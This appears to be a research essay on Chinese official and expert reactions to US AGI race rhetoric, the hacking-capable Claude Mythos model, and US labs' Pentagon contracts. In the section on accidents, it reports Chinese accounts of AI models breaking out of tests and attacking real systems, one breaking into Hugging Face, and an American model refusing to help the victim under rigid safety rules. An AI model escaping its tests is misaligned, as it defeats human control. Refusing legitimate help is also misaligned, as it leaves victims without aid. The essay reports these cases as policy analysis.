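William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the translation problem is imaginary. They told Kuo, in the interview *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, that Chinese authors use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably across thousands of documents, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They also said that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese phrase as a name for the same concept. Company leaders do often mean AGI in the strong sense. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said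 he expects human-level AI and then systems that improve themselves, but his usage doesn't establish what the Politburo meant.

The passages that Chan, Transformer and ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* discuss can mostly support either reading:

| Chinese text | Suggests AGI | Suggests general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI plan, 2017 | Lists the theory of general AI as a research subject | Mentions it once, in passing |
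| Politburo meeting, 2023, and a later People's Daily article | The article calls general AI "strong AI" that reasons in a human-like way | The article contrasts it with AI built for a single task |
| Industry ministry funding round | Makes general AI a focus area | Groups it with the metaverse and seeks data centers with only 1,024 chips |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Promises to explore paths to general AI | Commits to no method or date |

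ChinaTalk and Chan cite the People's Daily article as evidence that the Politburo meant something ordinary. The passage Chan translates is closer to describing AGI than they acknowledge, because human-like reasoning is a large part of what Americans mean by the term. But it does not suggest that the first country to develop AGI would dominate the others.

In June 2026 Lu Chuanying of Tongji University wrote that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI" (in a Tsinghua University collection, Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). The Five-Year Plan had used the Chinese phrase for AGI three months earlier, so Lu presumably took it to mean general-purpose AI there.

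### Is the Chinese state racing?

China's actions are easier to interpret than the terms it uses. Chan suggests that a government racing to build AGI would import as many Nvidia H200 chips as it could, put the country's data centers under central control, and stop Chinese labs from giving away their best models. As of February 2026, Beijing was instead limiting chip imports to help Chinese chipmakers, leaving data centers to companies such as Alibaba, and promoting open models.

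The chip imports are the weakest of Chan's three signs, because a government that expected a long race and a US supply cutoff partway through might also choose to build up its own chip industry first.

Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that China does have a "Manhattan Project-like" program, but that its goal is self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Chan, too, thinks American restrictions made that goal urgent, and all the restrictions named in the testimony came before the commission proposed its AGI program. Chinese companies supplied about 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia had held 90 percent or more of that market.

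None of this shows directly whether Beijing is alarmed. A Chinese leader could think AGI is decades away and still worry about what Americans might do in pursuit of it. The research on civilian policy also leaves out the armed forces, which Ó hÉigeartaigh has acknowledged knowing little about.

### The PLA Daily article

The clearest Chinese military statement about AGI is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in PLA Daily on January 21, 2025. The body of the article uses the English letters "AGI" throughout, so there is little doubt about its subject. Rong and Hu both work at the PLA's National Defense University. Hu Xiaofeng, who saw military promise in AlphaGo in 2016, has held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

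Rong and Hu think AGI will favor the attacker. The best defense would then be to strike first, which would create "new security dilemmas" and make war more likely. Armies also have no experience with AGI, so they could easily overestimate each other. Some scholars expect AGI to make war rarer, because wars often begin with a miscalculation and AGI would make better predictions. Rong and Hu reply that good predictions could also make leaders overconfident. The article closes by naming two priorities for the coming period, which are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against "an adversary's AGI surprise strike".

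This is close to the fear that American critics of racing attribute to China. But Rong and Hu base it on the speed and offensive power of the technology. They do not mention the commission's proposal, then two months old, or any other American statement about a race. Their sources include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They also assume that an adversary with AGI might attack, so they would probably learn little from a defense contract.

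The article is a signed piece in the military theory section on page 7, so it carries less authority than an editorial. An editor's afterword by Ye Chaoyang is more cautious about when general AI will arrive. Ye writes that whenever people think they are 90 percent of the way there, they look back and find they have barely passed 10 percent.

The article did not start a public campaign about the danger of American AGI. Its English translator found no public follow-up. PLA writers spent 2025 and 2026 on practical matters such as using DeepSeek and connecting AI to command systems. The discussion may have continued in secret, or editors may have lost interest.

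### An ordinary technology?

Most official Chinese writing describes AI in far less dramatic terms than American talk of an AGI race does. China's main economic planning agency, writing in the People's Daily, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If AI is like electricity, a rival who gets it a year earlier gains some money and some military advantage but does not win for good.

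Chinese technologists also expect to catch up. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in January 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone else has proved it works. Talk of an American victory should frighten Yao much less than Hu, who warned in 2016 that an army that fell behind in AI might never catch up.

Some of this calm lasted into the autumn of 2026. After Trump and Xi's September summit, China's foreign ministry responded to Trump's new name for AI by saying that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The ministry could have objected if it found the language threatening, though it had little reason to spoil a successful summit over a word.

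In an article that ChinaTechNews summarized in October, the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued more bluntly that a new name would not solve AI's economic problems, such as heavy spending that had done little for productivity outside the technology industry. Someone who holds this view is unlikely to worry much about American superintelligence.

In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The post also quotes Chinese lab leaders on AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief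 AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

The *Qiushi* article is a real change from February, when Chan found no sign in official statements that AGI might be close. But it may be only the journal's view, and it did not call for slowing down. The danger it described was losing control of AI rather than losing to the United States, and that danger gives China a reason to cooperate with Washington as well as to compete.

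### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman make the most careful argument that racing to build superintelligence would provoke China. Superintelligence is AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. They start by assuming, as advocates of a race do, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this.

They argue that if superintelligence could disable an enemy's nuclear weapons, China would have to treat an American project to build it as a threat to its survival. China could no longer resist once the project succeeded, so it would have to act beforehand. It might attack American data centers and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and hope that the war stayed limited. On the advocates' own assumptions, announcing a race therefore gives China a reason to attack the project before it succeeds.

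Katzke and Futerman also argue that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if the other did, and would race only if it expected the other to race. The table gives invented numbers for the value of each outcome to China, as an example of how rhetoric could matter in such a situation.

| | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 4 | 0 |
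| China races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance, in Beijing's view, that the United States will race. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) to China, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is below one third. American speeches would change China's choice if they raised Beijing's estimate from 20 to 40 percent, but not if they raised it from 60 to 80 percent, because China would already be racing.

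The argument works only if Beijing believes superintelligence is achievable and decisive. Katzke and Futerman take this assumption from the advocates of racing in order to criticize them, and do not claim to have shown that it is true. They accept that a rival might tolerate an American project if it did not know about the project, did not understand the stakes, or thought it could win the race.

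Chinese behavior up to the autumn of 2026 fits two of those exceptions. Officials who compare AI to electricity do not see the stakes as Katzke and Futerman define them, and Yao's confidence suggests some Chinese experts think they can keep up. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, unless the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

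If the Party's leaders come to share the belief in an intelligence explosion expressed in *Qiushi*, they may take American slogans about an AGI race more seriously than they did in 2024, when superintelligence was easier to dismiss. Such talk could then alarm Beijing more, even if American rhetoric doesn't intensify.

Katzke and Futerman also expect that outsiders could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which would make an agreement easier to verify. That is plausible for a government program at a guarded site, like the original Manhattan Project, but the leading American developers are companies that sell the same models to businesses and to the Pentagon. Chinese analysts judging whether this is a national project would have to look at how closely the companies work with the government, and defense contracts are some of the most visible evidence.

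### What race talk adds to chip controls and contracts

Race talk by itself is a poor guide to American intentions because it commits speakers to very little, and they often have other motives. Transformer describes companies invoking China to win contracts and avoid regulation, and Chinese analysts can read such accounts. American actions also sometimes contradict the talk. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest would be reluctant to sell H200 chips to its main rival.

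Talk of an AGI race could still affect how Beijing interprets American actions. Washington officially justified the October 2022 chip rules by pointing to the PLA, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note reports that the Biden administration was also trying to secure a lead over China in AGI. Speeches about winning the race make this second motive more believable. The motive matters because a Chinese company with no military customers can hope for an exemption if the rules are only about the PLA, but no Chinese company can ever qualify if they are meant to keep China from reaching AGI.

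Chinese scholars connect American talk of a race with the controls. Lu describes the White House's July 2025 policies, including the AI Action Plan, as an attempt to keep a generation's lead in technology through infrastructure and export controls. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, complains that "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions and that Washington increasingly presents export controls, investment limits and technology alliances as matters of national security. Xiao warns that if governments treat every advance in AI as one side's loss, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult.

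Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of competitors, which suggests Sun thinks the language of competition itself does some harm. But the Tsinghua center does research for China's foreign ministry, and these chapters are in English and draw on its regular talks with American experts. The chapters are better evidence of what Chinese experts want Americans to hear than of what the leadership fears.

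In a chapter in the same collection, Qi Haotian puts more weight on what armed forces do. Qi writes that each side often sees the other's new deployments as pressure and responds with equal or greater resources, so that both could "win the race but lose security". A lab's contract with the Pentagon is a step toward deployment, so if Qi is right, Beijing has more reason to react to the contracts than to the speeches.

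The AI Action Plan both declared a race for dominance and called for the government, particularly the Pentagon, to buy AI faster. It came out in the same month that the Pentagon announced its agreements with four labs. A software contract for office work is harder to see as innocent when the buyer has just announced that it is racing for dominance. This supports the military-integration view, but only by inference. Lu's list of the American policies behind the pursuit of AGI does not include the agreements.

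The most direct evidence that race talk has had an effect in China is one anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The account is secondhand, and the participant is unnamed. If the complaint is typical, race talk has mattered more by weakening the Chinese experts who want their own government to be careful than by making Beijing expect an attack.

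## How did Beijing react to Claude Mythos, a commercial model with strong hacking ability?

Claude Mythos gave Chinese officials a more concrete reason to worry than speeches did. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, less than six weeks after Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. No other leading American lab was on such bad terms with the Pentagon, so the case is the closest thing to a test of how China reacts to civilian capability alone. If Mythos still alarmed Beijing, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did little to reassure it.

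### The model and its users

Mythos is a general-purpose model, unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic said that some of this ability emerged from general improvements rather than deliberate training. A lab that trains a model to program better may therefore also make it better at hacking, and a foreign government cannot tell from the model whether the lab intended this.

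Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. It gave a limited version to selected organizations for defensive work through a program called Project Glasswing. Members included Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic named no Chinese company. Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were also members, and all four signed the Pentagon's agreements for classified networks on May 1. A suspicious Chinese officer could have noticed that, within a month, four military suppliers had access to Mythos, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic.

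On May 7, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for network defenders. A June update rivaled Mythos, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). OpenAI was a Pentagon supplier in good standing, so by the summer Chinese officials faced two American models with similar hacking ability, from labs with very different relations with the American military.

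### Chinese technologists in April

Chinese technology media gave Mythos what ChinaTalk describes as slightly grudging respect, and few writers doubted Anthropic's claims. Some were sympathetic to the company, especially after its dispute with the Pentagon. A pseudonymous writer on the technology site GeekPark defended the decision to withhold the model. This sympathy slightly supports the military-integration view, since refusing the Pentagon's terms seems to have helped Anthropic's reputation with some Chinese observers. But these observers were technology writers rather than defense planners, and Chinese programmers like Claude's coding tools even though some people call it "anti-China AI".

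Two other commentators wrote mostly about money, and neither was worried about the American military. Founder Park, a GeekPark offshoot for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies that wanted their flaws fixed first, with priority for those that shared its values. It also warned that weaker labs would struggle to learn from the best models once companies stopped selling them openly. Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, thought Anthropic was creating a new price tier, because it planned to charge Glasswing members much more for Mythos than for its previous top model.

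IDC's China analysts were much more alarmed. They complained that Glasswing members could use Mythos to improve their defenses and share what they learned, while Chinese security companies had to work alone and would probably fall further behind. They also pointed out that Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government offices rely on open-source software and common operating systems in which Mythos had already found serious flaws. The American members could repair their systems early, but Chinese organizations would not know what to repair. The analysts expected that as Mythos's abilities spread, states and criminals would attack China more efficiently and covertly.

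IDC probably overstated the effects of exclusion. When a Glasswing member fixes open-source software and publishes the fix, anyone can install it, including a Chinese bank. Mythos found and patched a flaw in FFmpeg, for example, which is an open-source media library. But Chinese users would get such fixes later than the members, and they would get no help with software that only Chinese organizations run.

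A Chinese security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an had a different worry, telling the technology outlet X.PIN that Mythos mattered more because it let people with no skill carry out serious attacks than because it gave hackers a stronger tool. Wen'an thought it sensible to let large companies prepare first. If amateurs are the main danger, American intentions hardly matter, because the attackers could just as easily be Chinese.

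These comments were made in the first days after the announcement, before Washington restricted foreign access to the model, so they are the clearest evidence of a reaction to a commercial product. They are also the least authoritative, because none came from an official.

### Zhou Hongyi's Chinese Mythos

On June 24 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, told a conference that China must have its own Mythos. He warned of a second era of "one-way transparency", according to *周鸿祎：网络安全面临第二次“单向透明”，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 中华网. The phrase presumably means that one side can see the other's weaknesses without exposing its own. He said that the United States was using Glasswing to protect its critical infrastructure, and that China could not sit and wait for the danger.

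Zhou proposed building an equivalent. He thought China should combine models, expert experience and databases of known flaws into teams of AI agents, rather than copy the American reliance on huge amounts of compute. This approach would also suit China because it has trouble buying advanced chips. 360 presented a flaw-finding system that it said was on Mythos's level, and recruited Chinese makers of chips, operating systems and databases for a joint defense program.

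There is some reason to doubt the claim to match Mythos. 360 said its system had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3 percent. Zhou was also selling the remedy for the danger he described. Even so, his speech is an example of an American commercial product prompting a Chinese effort to match it, with no defense contract involved.

### Officials' private worries

Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese officials were privately anxious about Mythos. According to its unnamed sources, the officials thought the model could be used as an offensive cyber weapon, and they resented Anthropic's refusal to give China access even for normal purposes. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* and the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard both relayed Bloomberg's findings.

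A model is an offensive weapon only if someone uses it to attack. Anthropic was unlikely to attack China on its own, so the officials presumably had the American government in mind. If so, they were already giving little weight to the blacklisting, as the capability-and-chips view predicts a cautious government would. They could also have meant criminals or other states that might get hold of the model, and neither secondhand account makes clear whom they meant.

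Both outlets drew on the same report, so their agreement does not confirm it. The leak also came a month before Xi Jinping was due in the United States, when Beijing had a reason to let Washington know it was worried.

Bloomberg's sources said that China had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic or other American developers. Officials were preparing measures, including sanctions and adding American AI firms to a list of restricted entities, in case Washington moved first against Chinese AI companies. Harm to Chinese companies would trigger the penalties, but the release of a dangerous model or a contract with the Pentagon would not be enough. The Next Web adds that a penalty would have little effect on Anthropic because it does not operate in China.

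China had retaliated on similar grounds in June, when it put export controls on two American rare-earth firms after the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to its list of military companies. But it responded to the October sanctions on five Chinese companies with only a threat.

### Chen Yixin's articles in 2023, 2025 and 2026

The most authoritative public reaction to Mythos came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In September 2026 he wrote about AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. He had also written for it in September 2023 and September 2025. Because the author, journal and month are the same, differences between the articles are more likely to reflect a change in official concerns.

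In 2023 Chen wrote that "our biggest hidden risk" was that attackers could damage China's critical information infrastructure. Liu reports in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* that Chen called the finance, energy, communications and transport networks key targets of attacks from abroad. Chen also mentioned AI as a tool of "cognitive warfare", or efforts to influence how people think. According to The Register (2023), he wanted China to have "a reliable and controllable security barrier".

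The second article appeared on September 16, 2025, two months after the Pentagon announced its agreements with four American labs. Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, reports that Chen now said the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity was "certain countries" suppressing its cyber industry and blocking its cooperation with others. Chen also accused the world's largest "hacker empire", by which he must have meant the United States, of attacking Chinese infrastructure with an extensive cyber arsenal. He called cyberspace a battlefield for major powers and mentioned that AI was leading a technological revolution.

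Jiang reports nothing about the Pentagon agreements or any American AI company. This does not prove that Chen ignored them, since a newspaper summary can leave things out. But China Daily is a state newspaper for foreign readers, and it would probably have reported a security minister's attack on American labs for working with the military. The agreements were also relevant to Chen's subject, and he could easily have cited them beside the cyber arsenal if he thought they had changed American intentions.

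Chen's third article came out on September 13, 2026, the date of Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026). This time AI was the whole subject. In the English translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, Chen calls it "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". He lists six risks, which are available in Chinese in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), from a financial news site:

1. Hostile forces use fake videos and AI-written text to threaten political security.
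2. AI transforms cyberattack and defense.
3. Foreign spies collect Chinese data more easily, and careless Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. Certain countries hold back others' technology with blacklists, controls and closed models, in the name of national security.
5. Opaque algorithms, corrupted data and unclear responsibility disrupt the way China governs society.
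6. AI changes warfare.

Chen discusses Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber under the second risk and treats them as the start of a new phase in which AI finds flaws on an industrial scale and fights other AI. He says "some countries and organizations" can now quickly find many flaws and link them into complex attacks, which puts China's critical infrastructure in serious danger. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China.

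In the Chinese text, Chen describes the two models as products of "American technology companies". In the same sentence, he moves from what the companies have released to what some countries can do, without mentioning any contract, government order or military program linking the two. Chen may assume that Washington can use whatever American companies build. He may also have meant that any state or criminal group with such a model is dangerous.

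The sixth risk gave Chen a better opportunity to make the military-integration argument. His example is the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he says AI helped to combine intelligence, advise commanders and identify targets. The Americans had reportedly used Anthropic's tools in that war, and Chen had named an Anthropic model four points earlier, so he could have presented the company as part of the American military. Instead, he focused on the use of AI in combat and named no company in connection with the war. Chen published other articles in 2026, including one in *Qiushi* in April, so this list is not a full record of his ministry's views.

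| Article | Main danger | Place of AI | American AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Attacks on critical infrastructure, many of them from abroad | A tool for influencing opinion | None in Liu's account |
| September 2025 | Foreign suppression of China's cyber industry | Leads a technological revolution | None in Jiang's account |
| September 2026 | No single one; the foreign dangers include hacking, espionage and technology controls | The whole subject | Chen names one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI |

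After the Pentagon's agreements of July 2025, Chen's emphasis moved toward the suppression of Chinese industry. After Mythos, he named American models and gave their hacking ability a separate heading. Both changes fit the capability-and-chips view better than the military-integration view, but they are modest. All three articles discuss attacks on infrastructure, so Mythos gave Chen a new example of a concern he already had. The 2023 and 2025 articles were also about digital security in general, while the article after Mythos was about AI and so was more likely to mention AI models anyway.

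The timing of the third article is weak evidence of how urgent the matter was. It came out the day before China's National Cybersecurity Week opened, and that event may explain the date better than Mythos or the approaching summit.

### Accidents as well as attacks

Other Chinese officials were worried that AI might escape its makers' control. On September 1 Wang Lihong, a senior cybersecurity official at the CAC, listed five AI risks for reporters, according to *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a report on the state news site 光明网. The second risk covered the growing hacking ability of frontier models and recent cases in which models had broken out of tests and attacked real systems. None of the five was about military use, but the fifth, "technological hegemony", included export controls and test reports that Wang said unfairly disparaged other countries' models.

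*智启新潮护安澜* (2026), a review of China's cybersecurity work in the CAC's journal 中国网信, discussed the same incidents two days after Chen's article. It described how an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. It reported that an American closed model had refused to help the victim because of rigid safety rules, and that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu had resolved the crisis. The story promoted Chinese technology, but it also warned of a danger that no hostile government had created.

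In *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an AFP article published by Gulf News, analysts connect Beijing's new concern with AI's hacking ability and related incidents. A small team of programmers in California had recently said it had used AI to build an attack that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told AFP that jumps in capability, high-profile incidents and the automation of AI development had made AI a higher priority for the government. Tse did not mention the labs' work for the Pentagon.

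### The September talks and the summit

According to a Nikkei Asia report cited in *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026), Washington's first priority for its September talks with Beijing was to curb cyberattacks directed by AI, while Beijing wanted to use the talks to reopen the question of chip export controls. Reuters reported separately that the US would propose that labs in both countries police themselves and share information to stop attacks from spreading. Both reports relied on anonymous sources.

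If Nikkei was right, China used a conversation about dangerous AI to ask for chips, much as it had used the 2024 Geneva talks to protest American restrictions. Neither report describes Beijing asking Washington to keep frontier models out of the Pentagon. That fits the view that defense contracts matter less to China than compute does. But governments tend to ask for things they might get, and if China had made this request, it would have had to explain why its own army was using DeepSeek.

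Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI in New York on September 20, during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the subject in one sentence. Trade negotiators were likely to raise trade grievances and unlikely to discuss how armies use AI.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP before the summit that both countries were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding" of the risks. Sun added that China feared "security" could become a tool for restricting its technology. Jia Zijian, the founder of a Singapore AI company, told AFP that if either country had an AI able to crack the other's most important passwords, the country without adequate defenses would feel exposed.

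Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would also sign a memorandum on preventing and handling crises between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ABC News lists outcomes on tariffs, coal and rare earths, but no relaxation of chip controls.

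Trump and Xi may have had little to do with the planned channel for AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced the plans before the two leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. As of November 17, the next round of talks had not yet taken place. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wanted each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents with its models, but neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

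An incident line is most useful when a model does something its owners did not intend, or when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. It offers no protection from a government that attacks on purpose. China's willingness to set one up is therefore some evidence that it was partly worried about accidents, though agreeing to a telephone line requires little of China.

### Capability, exclusion or expected use?

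Beijing could have feared Mythos because strong hacking ability is dangerous no matter who has it, because China could not use the model, or because Beijing expected American agencies to use the model against China. These explanations became harder to tell apart as the year went on.

China was excluded from access to Claude Mythos from the first day. In June, Washington cut off all foreign access, according to The Next Web. A Chinese official could have taken this as confirmation that the model was dangerous, as another attempt to hold China back, or as proof that the American government decides who may use a private lab's product. Axios found that OpenAI's comparable model met much less political resistance, and asked what had really caused the administration's concern about Anthropic's models. If hacking ability was not the full explanation, the decision looks more political, and a suspicious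 reader in Beijing would have had more reason to see it that way.

The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency was testing Mythos by August. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and spies on foreign communications, so the model was no longer purely civilian by the time Bloomberg described officials' anxiety and Chen wrote his article. This makes it harder to tell whether they were reacting to the model's capability or to its connection to American intelligence. The April comments mostly avoid this problem, but they reflect the views of technologists and consultants rather than officials.

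Complaints about exclusion may also hide a fear of attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, Chinese networks contain 100 flaws that a model like Mythos could find. Chinese defenders would repair 80 of them in time if they had the model, and none if they didn't. The table shows the number of remaining flaws multiplied by Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington would exploit them.

| | Chance of attack 10% | Chance of attack 50% |
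|---|---|---|
| China can use the model | 2 | 10 |
| China cannot use the model | 10 | 50 |

In the example, being shut out of Mythos adds 8 points of alarm if an attack seems unlikely and 40 if it seems as likely as not, so an official who deeply distrusts Washington has five times as much reason to resent it. The resentment Bloomberg reported could come from commercial disadvantage, fear of attack, or both. The example leaves out that access would also have given China the same hacking ability, which is one reason Anthropic and Washington refused it.

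Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic partly separates the effect of capability from that of defense contracts, because their models had similar hacking ability but only OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon. If defense contracts strongly affected Chinese alarm, GPT-5.5-Cyber should have worried officials at least as much as Mythos. Chen mentioned both models together without distinguishing between their makers, while the officials in Bloomberg's report were preoccupied with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted.

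The comparison also has weaknesses. Mythos came first and got more attention, Anthropic was more openly hostile to China, and Bloomberg's reporters may simply have asked about Mythos. By August, the NSA's tests had narrowed the difference between the labs, because a Chinese intelligence officer would probably care more about which American agencies had the model than whether its maker was still in dispute with Hegseth.

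## How has Beijing reacted to the labs' defense work?

A Chinese official who complains about American military AI could be objecting to a lab signing a contract, to the removal of the lab's usage limits, or to the use of its model in combat. The difference matters to a lab deciding whether to take military work, because the lab chooses whether to sign and can bargain over limits, but commanders decide what to do with the model afterwards. If Beijing objects only to combat use, it cares about the contract only as a step toward that use.

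### After the July 2025 agreements

On July 16, 2025, two days after the Pentagon announced its agreements with four American labs, China's Ministry of State Security published a warning about AI on WeChat. The ministry feared that malicious actors would use AI to fabricate disinformation, steal sensitive data and stir up ideological conflict, according to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025). The timing is probably a coincidence, because these are mostly the methods of spies, criminals and propagandists, and none of them depends on a contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon.

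The state press also reported no complaint about the labs in an article that the minister, Chen Yixin, published that September. So the ministry with the most reason to look for foreign threats does not seem to have treated the contracts as a major event.

That does not prove that Chinese officials said nothing publicly. Chinese ministries hold regular press briefings, and a spokesperson could have addressed the contracts briefly without many people abroad noticing. Officials could also have worried about the contracts in private.

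### Companies and China's power grids

In early March 2026, Beijing officially objected to companies working for the American military. A Shenzhen TV reporter had asked the foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was discussing partnerships with leading AI companies. Under the reported partnerships, the companies' tools would automatically search China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks for flaws the United States could exploit in a conflict.

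Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that Washington "even asks major tech companies to directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets", and that this had a "grave global impact" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

Mao Ning's statement is the best support for the military-integration view among the official statements of that spring. She objected to the relationship between the government and the companies, and her use of "even" presented it as worse than ordinary hacking. Beijing objected while the partnerships were still only under discussion.

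But Mao Ning also said that the United States had been attacking China's critical infrastructure, and gaining hidden access to it for later use, before AI was developed enough to help. By her account, American intentions were already hostile, and the companies would only make an existing threat more efficient. The reported project was also unusual because it targeted Chinese power grids. Such a plan would alarm Beijing even if the Pentagon wrote all the software itself, so Beijing's reaction to it is weak evidence of how it regards a contract for summarizing documents.

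Mao Ning added that China had made its "deep concern" clear to the Americans "through multiple channels". Private protests would be better evidence than a press briefing, because diplomats gain no publicity from them. But her wording doesn't make clear whether the protests were about the companies or about American hacking in general.

### The "Terminator" warning

On March 11, twelve days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a reporter questioned Chinese defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin, citing both the Pentagon's demand that American technology companies allow unrestricted military use of AI and the American military's heavy use of AI tools in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Western media had reported that Claude played a part in both operations, according to a China Daily article that Fudan University republished.

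Jiang made four objections, which the ministry's bilingual text gives in this order:

1. Militarizing AI without restriction.
2. Using AI as a tool to violate other countries' sovereignty.
3. Letting AI influence decisions about war too much.
4. Letting algorithms decide who lives and who dies.

Jiang said that such choices weaken ethical restraint and accountability in war and could lead to a loss of control over the technology. Jiang added that the disaster in the American film *The Terminator*, in which machines fight humans, might then come true.

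His complaint about militarization "without restriction" responds to the Pentagon's demand that companies drop their limits. His complaints about sovereignty and decisions in war are about combat. So is the one about giving algorithms power over life and death, but it also relates to those limits, because fully autonomous weapons were one of the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow. None of the four complaints is about a company signing a contract.

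The Chinese text allows a slightly broader reading than the ministry's English version, in which Jiang objects to "the unrestricted application of AI by the military". The Chinese phrase is closer to pushing ahead with the militarization of AI without restriction, which could include recruiting companies. But Jiang was answering a question about unrestricted use, so the narrower reading is more likely.

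Jiang did not name a company. AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) supplied the names, reporting that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic and cleared Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, for classified work. If Jiang had wanted to attack the labs, he could have cited Grok's clearance as a recent example of a lab moving further into the American military.

He also did not say that China was in danger. The countries whose sovereignty he defended were presumably Venezuela and Iran, and the loss of control he described would threaten everyone. Unlike the commerce ministry in its replies to American chip rules, he threatened no countermeasures. He came closest to China's own fears when he opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance". That is a complaint about American capability as well as American aims, so it fits both views.

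### What Chinese officials saw in Iran

A month later, Chen Yixin wrote about the Iran war in *Qiushi* for Chinese Communist Party officials. *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026) surveys the threats facing China, from Taiwan and terrorism to espionage and energy supplies. Party members generally treat what appears in *Qiushi* as a political guideline, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026), so the article carries more weight than a spokesman's answer.

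Chen wrote that technological competition between great powers had reached the stage of "close-quarters combat". As evidence, he listed five uses of AI in the war: combining intelligence, helping commanders make decisions, identifying targets, supporting operations and influencing how people think. He said these had shown the world AI's enormous influence on the future of war "and even on human civilization".

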